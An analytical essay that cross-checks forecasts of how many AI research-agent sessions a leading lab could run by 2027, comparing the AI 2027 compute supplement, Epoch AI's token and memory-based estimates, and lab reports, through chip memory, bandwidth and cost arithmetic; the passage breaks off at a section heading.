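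The figure of 440 sessions per chip assumes grouped-query attention, a common technique in which several parts of the model share one set of keys and values. Dean allows for this in a footnote, and it cuts the cache to a tenth of its size. The cache holds two sets of numbers for every token at every layer. Dean's model has 250 layers and a width of 50,000, so at half a byte per number, a history of 20,000 tokens would take 250 GB without the technique, and only 44 sessions would fit on a chip. With it, the cache takes 25 GB and 440 sessions fit.

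The quarterly figures also follow from the formula, at points between the two extremes. If each replica in the first quarter covers four chips and serves 300 sessions, the weights take up 5 TB and the caches 7.5 TB. Four chips can move 2,880 TB a second, so each session gets 230 tokens a second, which matches the table. The 300,000 copies would then run on about 1,000 replicas. The figures for later quarters follow if each replica covers about six chips.

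### What the calculation leaves out

Dean's formula considers only memory, but with so many sessions sharing the weights, the chips might run out of computing power first. Writing 69 million tokens a second with a model that uses all 10 trillion parameters for every token would take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a second. In the first quarter, the company's 400,000 H100e provide 4 × 10²⁰ with 16-bit numbers and at most four times as much with 4-bit numbers. Even with 4-bit numbers, the chips would have to run at 86 per cent of their maximum rate, not counting the work of reading new input, compared with the 65 per cent that Epoch AI found by fitting real benchmark runs.

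The numbers are achievable with a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. Dean measures size in "dense-equivalent" parameters and, for example, counts a model with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active, as roughly 10 trillion. This model needs a quarter of the arithmetic of a dense model with 10 trillion parameters. But its weights fill 10 TB, so a single chip has room for 240 sessions instead of 440. The company could still run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second by spreading each replica over eight chips.

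A larger problem is that the formula assumes chips move data at their full rated bandwidth. Epoch AI found that real systems reached about 30 per cent of it. At 30 per cent, the 300,000 copies would each write 69 tokens a second, about 5 times human speed instead of 17 times. Speculative decoding could raise this to perhaps 110 to 140 tokens a second.

The fast extreme looks even less realistic. At 1,350 tokens a second, the model has 0.74 milliseconds for each token, or about three microseconds for each of its 250 layers, including communication among the ten chips. Epoch AI's model of current systems has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, which alone would keep the speed below 200 tokens a second unless the AI produced several tokens per step. Dean acknowledges that the result depends on fast enough links between chips, and that the curves relating speed to the number of copies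 don't fully account for communication.

An error in the other direction offsets some of this. Dean allows 1.25 megabytes of cache per token, while Kimi K2.6 needs 35 kilobytes. Current coding agents have longer histories than Dean assumed, but at Kimi's rate the median request in Quilici and colleagues' benchmark, which has 88,000 tokens, takes only about 3 GB. Even if a much larger model needed four times as much cache per token, the request would take about 12 GB, half the total Dean allows. The chips could then serve more sessions or run them faster, until they reached the limit on computing power.

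The forecast also has two small inconsistencies:

- The quarterly table describes the models as using 8-bit numbers, but the worked example uses 4-bit ones. At 8 bits, both the weights and the caches double in size, and a chip can hold only 120 sessions.
- A footnote gives the chip 360 memory stacks of 24 GB each, which adds up to 8.6 TB instead of 17.8 TB. The footnote is probably wrong, because Dean's figures for a planned Nvidia chip imply about 48 GB for a stack of that height.

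### How much depends on the special chip

The imagined chip is plausible in size. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, which companies can already buy, has slightly more memory and somewhat less bandwidth. But the rack has much more computing power, which a company would have to pay for even if its AI researchers did not need it.

The difference matters because Dean sets the budget in computing power and then converts it into bandwidth. For each H100e of computing power, the special chip provides the bandwidth of two H100s, while Nvidia's B200 provides slightly less than that of one. To get the fourth quarter's bandwidth from B200s, the company would need about 910,000 of them, or 2.3 million H100e, which is about 15 per cent of its compute instead of 6.

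The cost gap is just as wide. Dean prices the special chip at $600,000, with no profit margin for an outside designer, so 10,000 of them would cost $6 billion. At the forecast's prices, B200s with the same total bandwidth would cost about $45 billion, and Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chips about $38 billion.

Dean also considers the wafer-sized chips made by Cerebras, which keep data in memory on the processor. Each has 5,800 times the bandwidth of an H100 but holds only 44 GB, so storing the weights of the 10-trillion-parameter model would take 114 chips, each costing at least $2 million. They would suit a small number of very fast copies better than hundreds of thousands.

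### 600,000 copies or a million?

The forecast's summary instead gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of 2027. The table compares these figures with the scenario's, with 50 times human speed taken as about 670 tokens a second.

| Part of the forecast | Time in 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly table | First quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
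| Scenario | March | 200,000 | 400 | 80 million |
| Quarterly table | Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Scenario | September | 300,000 | 670 | 200 million |
| Quarterly table | Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |
| Summary | End of year | 1 million | 670 | 670 million |

The scenario and the quarterly table nearly agree on total output. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies in September, fewer than the 500,000 in the table but at higher speed.

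The summary's figure of a million copies is harder to reconcile with the table, because those copies would produce 2.6 times as much as the table's 600,000. With 25 GB of cache per session, 10,000 of the special chips could run a million copies at no more than 288 tokens a second each. They could reach 670 if each cache were about 10 GB, which is plausible for a model with a fifth of the parameters, but Dean does not explain the difference. The figure of 600,000 is safer to quote because it comes with a chip budget that supports it.

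In AI 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies in March 2027 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, or four copies per sped-up programmer. This equivalence covers only coding, and the company still relies on its human staff to choose which research to pursue.

### Which parts are guesses

Dean rates how well founded each section of the forecast is. The sections on chip production and on which companies get the chips are "uncertain but informed". The section that divides up the company's compute, which includes the 6 per cent, is "a best guess not an informed forecast". The section on copies and speeds is also "uncertain but informed", but Dean warns that it depends far more than the first two on AI progressing as quickly as in the scenario.

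The copy counts are less reliable than that label suggests, because they depend on the 6 per cent. At a fixed speed, halving the percentage halves the number of copies. Dean also "naively" assumes that the company values more copies and faster copies about equally. A company that cared only about the number of copies could use the same chips to run 1.8 million in the first quarter, six times the figure in the table, at 45 tokens a second each.

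### The forecast against actual compute

The supply of chips has so far come close to the forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs use, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares this with the world total. Epoch AI's H100e is the same unit as Dean's.

| | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
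| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 16 million in operation, 20 million sold |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | 386,000 H100e |
| Leading company, average for 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e |
| Leading company, average for 2026 | 4 million H100e | 3.8 to 4.4 million H100e |
| Leading company's power, 2026 | 6 GW | 5 to 6 GW |

The later averages are interpolations between year-end figures for OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The average for 2025 is a range because it depends on whether OpenAI added compute at a constant percentage rate or in equal amounts through the year.

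The comparison for 2026 relies on outside forecasts, cited by Epoch AI in May, that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW of capacity by the end of the year. That suggests roughly fourfold growth in computing power. OpenAI would then start 2027 with about 7 million H100e, the same as AI 2027's average for the first quarter. The outside forecasts may include compute that cloud companies use to sell access to the labs' models, which the labs could not simply switch to research.

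The scenario was less accurate on this point than its supplement. A footnote in AI 2027 gives OpenBrain 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW in late 2025. The 2 GW is very close to OpenAI's 1.9 GW, but the compute figure is over 40 per cent too high.

Dean expected the leading company to spend $30 billion or $40 billion on compute in 2026 (two tables give different figures), while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion. OpenAI therefore seems to be paying more than expected for roughly the expected amount of compute. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, whereas Dean expected computing power to become steadily cheaper.

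OpenAI's internal plans for 2027 call for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, which would power 17 to 22 million H100e, depending on how quickly chips become more energy-efficient. The forecast has 15 to 20 million. But the company with the most compute may not have the best model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, about two-thirds as much as OpenAI.

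This evidence supports the first two numbers in the calculation, the world's stock of compute and the leading company's share of it. It does not test the copy counts, which also depend on the 6 per cent, the special chip and the size of the model, all of which are still assumptions.

### Revisions since 2025

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace overall, but that compute growth was mostly on pace. The largest training run may be an exception. The group's best guess was that no company had used much more compute for one run than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it was very unsure because companies rarely publish the figures.

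This exception affects the number of copies because Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model assumes a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by early 2027. If companies train smaller models instead, the same chips can run more copies, though those copies may be less capable.

The AI Futures Project has also become less optimistic about chip supply in later years, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a separate scenario that draws on Dean's work. In 2025 the group forecast 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030; a draft of the Europe 2031 page gives the newer figure as 300 GW. The main reason for the slower growth is a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest features on chips. Annual growth falls from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031. Since 2.2 is almost exactly the rate Dean used through 2027, the revision hardly changes the copy counts for that year.

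The expected timing, however, has moved earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The team, which includes Dean, now expects AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Before this update, the member who expected it soonest gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

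An earlier start would probably mean fewer copies at first, because the company would have to use the chips it already had. If it filled Dean's first-quarter budget of 400,000 H100e with B200s instead of the special chip, it would have 44 per cent of the forecast bandwidth. By the same formula, that is enough for about 130,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, or 300,000 at roughly 100.

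## Epoch AI's 2025 estimate: counting tokens at OpenAI

Dean's forecast depends on a chip and a company that did not exist when he wrote it. In October 2025 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a simpler estimate for OpenAI. They divided the number of tokens its models handle in a day by the number that would match one person's working day. They got about 7 million "digital workers", compared with 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer. Their 90 per cent interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

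These are human-equivalent workers, not sessions, and the estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do.

### How many tokens OpenAI handled in a day

Epoch AI counted the tokens in two ways. One started from hardware:

- total compute: about 1.1 million H100e, inferred from press reports
- share used for inference: 44 per cent, or about 480,000 H100e
- useful arithmetic: about 10²⁵ FLOP a day
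- arithmetic per token: 100 to 600 billion FLOP, if GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters
- result: roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day

The 10²⁵ FLOP is about 12 per cent of what 480,000 H100s could do at full speed with 8-bit numbers. Using the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges for utilisation (5 to 30 per cent) and GPT-5's size would give results from about 7 trillion to 250 trillion tokens. The calculation also treats all of OpenAI's inference as GPT-5's, although smaller models probably handled some of it.

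The other count started from the number of messages ChatGPT handled, which was 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. Three more months of growth at that rate gives about 4 billion. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added 25% for the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and arrived at 20 trillion. Its final estimate, a mixture of the two counts, has a median of about 19 trillion.

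Epoch AI's allowance for the API was too low. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, OpenAI announced that same month that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day, about twice what Epoch AI had assumed. Correcting this raises the daily total only from 20 trillion to about 25 trillion, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

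A more serious problem is that the post uses both "process" and "generate" for the same 19 trillion tokens. Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 words, far more than most chat replies, so the figure presumably includes hidden reasoning or the text that the model reads. The post also compares its total with about 35 trillion tokens a day at Google. In its 2026 work on the compute crunch, however, Epoch AI judged that a later Google figure very likely counted both input and output, and assumed that models read eight tokens for every one they write. At that ratio, OpenAI's models would have written about 2 trillion tokens a day, and the number of digital workers would fall to a ninth of the estimate. Excluding all input goes too far, since people also spend part of their working day reading, but counting input makes the estimate of 7 million more likely to be too high than too low.

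### How many tokens make a working day

Epoch AI converted tokens into workers using both human thinking speed and METR's timed software tasks. At a thinking speed of 240,000 tokens per working day, 19 trillion tokens equal about 80 million workers. That speed is based on 380 words (about 500 tokens) a minute, a figure from the 2023 forecast *What will GPT 2030 look like?*. The forecast took it from a psychological study by Korba.

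Korba reported two speeds. People think in flashes of words at about 380 words a minute, which would be about 4,200 words a minute if spelled out in full sentences. The forecast used the lower speed because it is close to how fast people read and listen. Language models mostly reason in something nearer to full sentences, so using the higher speed is also reasonable. That would put a working day at 2.7 million tokens and reduce the estimate of 80 million workers to 7 million.

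Measured by the METR tasks, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the same traffic equals 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate can therefore range from 2.4 million to 80 million workers, depending on the measure used.

The METR measure is better suited to estimating labour because it starts from completed work, but it assumes that a day-long task needs only eight times the tokens of an hour-long one. The token count also depends on the reasoning setting the user chooses. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at its high setting as at its minimal one on the same benchmarks. The high setting also produced much better answers, so a lab can't count more workers just by switching to the minimal one.

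Token use at Meta provides a rough plausibility check. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per working day. That is equivalent to four digital workers per employee if the conversion is based on human thinking speed, but only an eighth of one if it uses the METR figure that requires the most tokens per worker. The lower number is more plausible because people still did most of the work at Meta.

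Epoch AI combined the two measures because it doubted that either would hold for every kind of task. For example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than a person's thinking time would suggest. The combined median of 7 million workers implies about 2.7 million tokens per working day, close to the middle of the METR range, so the thinking-speed measure seems to have affected the top of the interval more than the median. The post's subtitle refers to "tens of millions" of workers, which is higher than the figure in the text.

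### The brain as a yardstick

Some older estimates divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, as *Counting AGIs* also assumed, then 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million is 70 times larger, though Epoch AI gives the difference as around 500 times. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, so it may be left over from a draft that matched the subtitle.

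The factor of 70 still overstates the gap, because the 100,000 brain-equivalents run around the clock, whereas a digital worker stands for eight hours of work a day. The same arithmetic gives about 350,000 brain-equivalents working eight-hour days, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

The rest of the gap comes from the computation used per token. A brain that thinks 500 tokens a minute at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, 200 to 1,200 times as much as GPT-5. The brain method assumes that AI needs that much computation to do a person's work. The token method is based on tasks that GPT-5 has completed with much less, so it should be more accurate for those tasks. But it can't be used to estimate how much computation is needed for tasks GPT-5 hasn't completed. If those need long reasoning, as Greenblatt suggested, the true count for them could fall towards the brain-based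 one.

### Scaling the estimate down to research

The 7 million workers would use all of OpenAI's inference compute, including the compute that serves its customers. A lab automating its research would have much less to spare. Suppose it gave its AI researchers 5 per cent of its total compute, slightly less than the 6 per cent in Dean's forecast, instead of the 44 per cent that goes to inference. The count would fall from 7 million to about 800,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 45,000 to 34 million.

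| Measure of a working day | Tokens per day | Workers on all inference compute | Workers on 5 per cent of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | 9 million |
| METR tasks, lowest token use | 800,000 | 24 million | 2.7 million |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 2.7 million | 7 million | 800,000 |
| METR tasks, highest token use | 8 million | 2.4 million | 270,000 |
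| Brain-equivalents, eight hours | none | 350,000 | 40,000 |

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, gives an estimate near the lower end of the METR range. It uses API prices and the cost of running chips to estimate that an H100 does the equivalent of one hour of expert labour in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, five per cent of OpenAI's compute in late 2025, or about 55,000 H100e, would do about 330,000 eight-hour days of work every day if it ran around the clock. The estimate is not a fully independent check, because it also rests on tests of AI agents against timed human experts.

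The numbers are smaller when counted in sessions. The 5 per cent share would handle about 25 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 sessions at 50 tokens a second each if the models only wrote. If they read eight tokens for every one they wrote, the same share would support about 55,000 sessions.

Any of these counts would be much larger than the frontier labs' human workforce. Epoch AI puts the labs' combined staff at about 10,000, many of them not researchers. Even the 40,000 brain-equivalents would be four times that number, though the comparison assumes the models could do the researchers' jobs.

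### Why the limit to feasible tasks matters more in research

In routine work, the condition "on tasks the model can do" mostly limits the size of the market. A company that needs 10,000 documents translated gets the full value of the translations even if the model cannot negotiate a contract. Research tasks, however, depend on one another. Someone has to choose the question, design the experiment, write the code, notice that a result looks wrong and decide what to try next. If 800,000 workers can only write the code, they will soon have to wait for someone else to decide what they should write.

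AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI can do half the work of a 100-day project, and does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 50.5 days, which is slightly less than a twofold gain. If AI can do 90 per cent of the work at that speed, the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster. Once AI does its part this quickly, running more copies barely shortens the project, but it can become much shorter if AI becomes able to do one more kind of task.

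METR's software tasks cover only some of these steps. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The paper points out that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. The number of tokens GPT-5 uses for an hour of debugging is a poor guide to how many that coordination would need, or whether any number would be enough.

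A direct test suggests that current models still can't do important parts of AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the technique's gains. The test covered only one technique, and the results are early. But because 15 per cent was the best attempt, the test gives little reason to think that a lab could close the gap by running the same agents many more times.

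Agents that cannot complete such a project can still speed up the people who do. The best evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. In the 100-day example, the pace doubles if AI does half the work almost instantly, but it could also double if AI did more of the work less quickly.

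### What has changed since October 2025

Models can now do considerably more tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with 50 per cent reliability. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 6 hours with GPT-5.2 in 2025 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

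Scores on office work have risen too. When Anson Ho tried to automate his own job at Epoch AI in February, the models failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent on average on a larger set of the institute's regular tasks in October 2026. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores don't measure the rate of progress, but much more of the work now meets the estimate's condition than when Epoch AI made the estimate.

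Token use has grown even faster than the horizon. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or 21.6 trillion a day, through its API alone (OpenAI 2026). That is more than the 19 trillion a day that Epoch AI estimated for the whole company six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens across the industry is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens that the world's chips could supply from a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. Research agents therefore face growing competition from customers for the same chips.

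The kind of traffic has also changed. Quilici and colleagues report that agents with long histories now dominate the work of serving models, so multiplying chat messages by an average length no longer gives a sensible token total. Each time an agent returns to its history, the same tokens can be counted again, although nearly all of them are already cached.

OpenAI's heaviest internal user shows how much counting input tokens can distort an estimate of digital workers. In June 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that person used about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is 3.3 billion a day, or about 1,200 digital workers at 2.7 million tokens each. If the agents read 25 tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for coding, and only output tokens are counted, the figure drops to 47 workers. It drops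 to six if the ratio of input to output matches the median request in Quilici and colleagues' recordings. Li and Bye's 2026 estimate avoids the problem by counting the sessions that fit on the chips instead of the tokens they process.

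## Epoch AI's 2026 estimate: counting memory chips

In October 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI published *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which starts from the memory that goes into AI chips worldwide and needs no data on any company's traffic. It estimates that the chips could run 33 to 171 million sessions of frontier models at once, or about 1.9 billion of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists the three inputs as memory supply, serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of an agent's work. The sessions cover all use of AI worldwide, so one lab's research agents would be a small part of the total.

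### Why memory is the limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. AI chips took over 90 per cent of all the HBM made in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and demand exceeded supply by enough that prices jumped in early 2026. Designers cannot ship AI chips without memory, so the HBM supply caps the total they can ship. Li therefore does not have to forecast separately how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD will each sell.

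Memory is also a sensible unit for counting agents, because it has to hold the weights and every session's KV cache. Introl's *The AI Memory Supercycle* lists 80 GB of HBM for an Nvidia H100 and up to 288 GB for a GB300. A given supply of HBM makes 3.6 times as many H100s as GB300s, but it holds the same amount of data either way.

The cap doesn't cover Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, which need no HBM. A count based on memory would be too high if some other part ran short first, such as the advanced packaging that Dean included in his forecast.

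### From memory to sessions

The calculation has two steps:

*GB300-equivalents = HBM shipped ÷ HBM on one GB300*

*sessions = GB300-equivalents × sessions per GB300*

For the first step, Li projects HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027. We can roughly estimate the number of chips from the DeepSeek result, in which Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 chips, or 48 per chip. At that rate, 1.9 billion sessions would need about 40 million GB300-equivalents, with 11.5 billion gigabytes of memory in total. Epoch AI counts 1.5 million GB300s and 1.9 million GB200s in the world at the end of 2025.

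Forty million GB300-equivalents is plausible. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the chips would amount to 100 million H100e, the world total Dean forecast for the end of 2027. Past shipments are also consistent with this figure. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips shipped since 2022 by the memory bandwidth of each and found a total of about 70 million TB a second, growing 4.1-fold a year. Depending on which versions of the chips were sold, the total could be between 68 and 75 million. If the 70 million total describes the end of 2025, reaching 40 million GB300-equivalents two years later requires growth of only about 2.2-fold a year.

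Li and Dean therefore seem to expect similar hardware. Their counts differ because of what they assume runs on it, and for whom.

The second step, sessions per chip, is easiest to measure for models with public weights, because anyone can run tests on them. When Quilici and colleagues ran the 384 sessions on the B300s, 91 per cent of the input was already in the chips' fast memory, and the sessions' histories only just exceeded the space available. With 196 sessions on eight B200s, that share fell to 73 per cent, and the server fetched nearly 20 per cent of the input from slower, ordinary memory.

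Longer histories would lower the count. A tenth of the requests in the benchmark had more than 272,000 tokens of input, about three times the median. If every research agent had a history that long, the B300 machine's cache would hold about 160 sessions instead of 384, and the worldwide count would fall from 1.9 billion to roughly 800 million.

The number of copies a system can run also depends on how fast each copy needs to be. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports tests with short inputs in which a B300 system gave a single DeepSeek V4 Pro session 216 tokens a second, while a B200 system serving 64 sessions gave each one 40. Quilici and colleagues note that settings with the most sessions per system, where replies start slowly, still suit batch jobs and very long-running agents. Many research agents would fit that description, so a lab could run more of them on each system than it would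 sessions for paying customers.

### Why frontier models give a much lower count

Outsiders cannot run this test on Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models, because the companies keep the weights private. They can instead compare the cost of serving an agent for an hour with the cost of running a chip for an hour. If the two are equal, one chip can serve one agent.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the lowest and highest results from a comparison of five models. Claude Fable 5 has the fewest sessions, 30 to 60 million, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has the most. On 40 million chips, that is about one session per chip for Fable 5 and 48 for DeepSeek.

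Total model size can't explain a gap that wide, because Kimi K3, which Quilici and colleagues use as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, has only 1.75 times as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable 5 may use more of its parameters for each token, keep a larger cache or run at a higher speed. But aistack's test of Kimi K3 reached only two sessions per B300 chip, so one or two sessions per chip is not absurd for a very large model.

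Profit may explain part of the gap. Labs charge more for an agent-hour through an API than it costs them to run, so an estimate that treated the price as the cost would overstate how many chips each agent uses.

Li and Bye calculate that if 20 per cent of the compute served customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. At the same rate, all of it would bring in $13 to $26.5 trillion. Dividing each end of that range by the matching number of Fable 5 sessions gives about $50 per agent-hour. With one session per chip, a chip would take about six weeks to earn back the roughly $50,000 that Dean's forecast implies for a B200, before electricity and other costs. Either today's prices are far above the cost of serving, or a chip would earn much less once so many agents were on sale. If prices are far above cost and Li relied on them, the frontier range is too low.

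### From sessions to workers

A session that never stops runs for 4.2 times as many hours a week as a full-time employee works. Li and Bye therefore equate the frontier sessions with about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and the DeepSeek sessions with 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The comparison counts only hours. If we count tokens instead, a session writing 30 tokens a second around the clock equals about 11 workers based on human thinking speed, or between a third of a worker and three workers based on the METR tasks. The frontier sessions could therefore match anywhere from 11 million to 1.8 billion workers, but only on tasks the models can do. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

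The estimate also assumes that the chips are running, but Epoch AI points out that its data track chips shipped, some of which companies may never install. Delays in installing chips also matter a great deal because production is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If memory shipments grow at the same rate, nearly two-thirds of the three-year total will ship in 2027. A six-month lag in building data centres would then leave about 40 per cent of the chips idle at the end of that year and lower the frontier range to between 20 and 104 million sessions.

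Chips could also sit idle for lack of customers. Li and Bye expect the leading developers' revenue to reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually. That is well below the $2.6 trillion or more that a fifth of the compute could earn at current prices. They leave open whether demand will catch up or there will be a glut of agents. A glut would help a lab automate its research, since it could run research agents on the idle chips at little extra cost.

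### Why computing power is a poor guide

Li's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, helps to explain why he counted memory. In Li's figures, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If that continued for two years, a forecast that assumed the number of agents grows in proportion to H100e would be too low by a factor of about three.

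For example, 100,000 H100e of computing power can come from either 100,000 H100s or 40,000 GB300s. On the H100s, each replica of DeepSeek V4 Pro needs two eight-chip servers, because the model's weights fill 0.8 TB and one server has only 0.64 TB of memory.

| Chips | Chips per replica | Total memory | Memory left for KV caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 16 | 8,000 TB | 3,000 TB |
| 40,000 GB300s | 8 | 11,500 TB | 7,500 TB |
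| 40,000 GB300s | 72 | 11,500 TB | 11,100 TB |

All three rows have the same H100e, but the GB300s have room for 2.5 to 3.7 times as many sessions. In the second row, most of the gain comes from the GB300s' larger total memory. In the last row, more than half of the gain comes from storing fewer copies of the weights, because 72 closely linked chips share one copy. The index therefore has to include communication between chips.

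Actual differences can be even larger, because newer chips also benefit from faster number formats and better-tuned software. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 when running Qwen3.5, another downloadable model.

Counting memory has a similar weakness, because it ignores how fast the memory and processors are. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 288 GB per chip according to Introl, so by memory one Rubin chip counts as one GB300. Yet Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on recorded coding-agent work. Koparkar works for Nvidia, which made the measurement, and "up to" presumably refers to the most favourable setting. But even if the chips shipped in 2027 could each run only twice as many sessions as a GB300, the frontier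 range would rise to between 54 and 280 million.

### One lab's slice

Suppose that one lab has 10 per cent of these chips and uses 5 per cent of its share for research agents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, an average of about 7 to 10 per cent each, so 10 per cent is at the upper end. The 5 per cent is close to the 6 per cent in AI 2027.

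The research agents would then have 0.5 per cent of the world's chips, or about 200,000 GB300-equivalents. That is enough to run 165,000 to 855,000 sessions of a frontier model, which would work as many hours as 0.7 to 3.6 million full-time employees. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Sessions |
|---|---|
| None | 165,000 to 855,000 |
| The lab has 5 per cent of the chips | 83,000 to 428,000 |
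| The lab has 20 per cent of the chips | 330,000 to 1.7 million |
| Research agents get 1 per cent of the lab's chips | 33,000 to 171,000 |
| Research agents get 20 per cent of the lab's chips | 660,000 to 3.4 million |
| Data centres open six months late | 100,000 to 520,000 |
| Chips shipped in 2027 run twice as many sessions | 270,000 to 1.4 million |
| The lab's model is as cheap to serve as DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.5 million |

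The calculation multiplies a lab's share of the world's chips by the share of those chips it gives to research, so errors in the two can compound. If a lab had 5 per cent of the world's chips and gave 1 per cent of them to research, it would run 17,000 to 86,000 sessions. If it had 20 per cent and gave a fifth of them to research, it would run 1.3 to 6.8 million. A lab could change the share it gives to research within days, but getting a larger share of the world's chips takes years of orders and construction.

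AI 2027's forecast of 600,000 copies at the end of 2027 falls inside the main range, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Dean assumed twice as much computing power, chips designed for inference, and a speed of 430 tokens a second for each copy. At 30 tokens a second, 855,000 of Li's sessions would produce a tenth of the output of Dean's 600,000 copies.

The choice of model changes the count more than anything else in the table, but a lab could run more than one. If it gave four-fifths of its research agents' chips to a frontier model and the rest to a model that needs as few chips per session as DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could run 132,000 to 684,000 sessions of the frontier model and 1.9 million of the other.

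## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research agents

The estimates so far are of how many copies a company could run. Since June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on the agents they already use in their research, and OpenAI's are detailed enough to estimate how many sessions it runs. In October, the average member of its research staff had about two agents running at any hour of a working day. That is a few thousand sessions at once, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands Dean forecast for 2027, but the number is growing quickly.

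### Counting by running time

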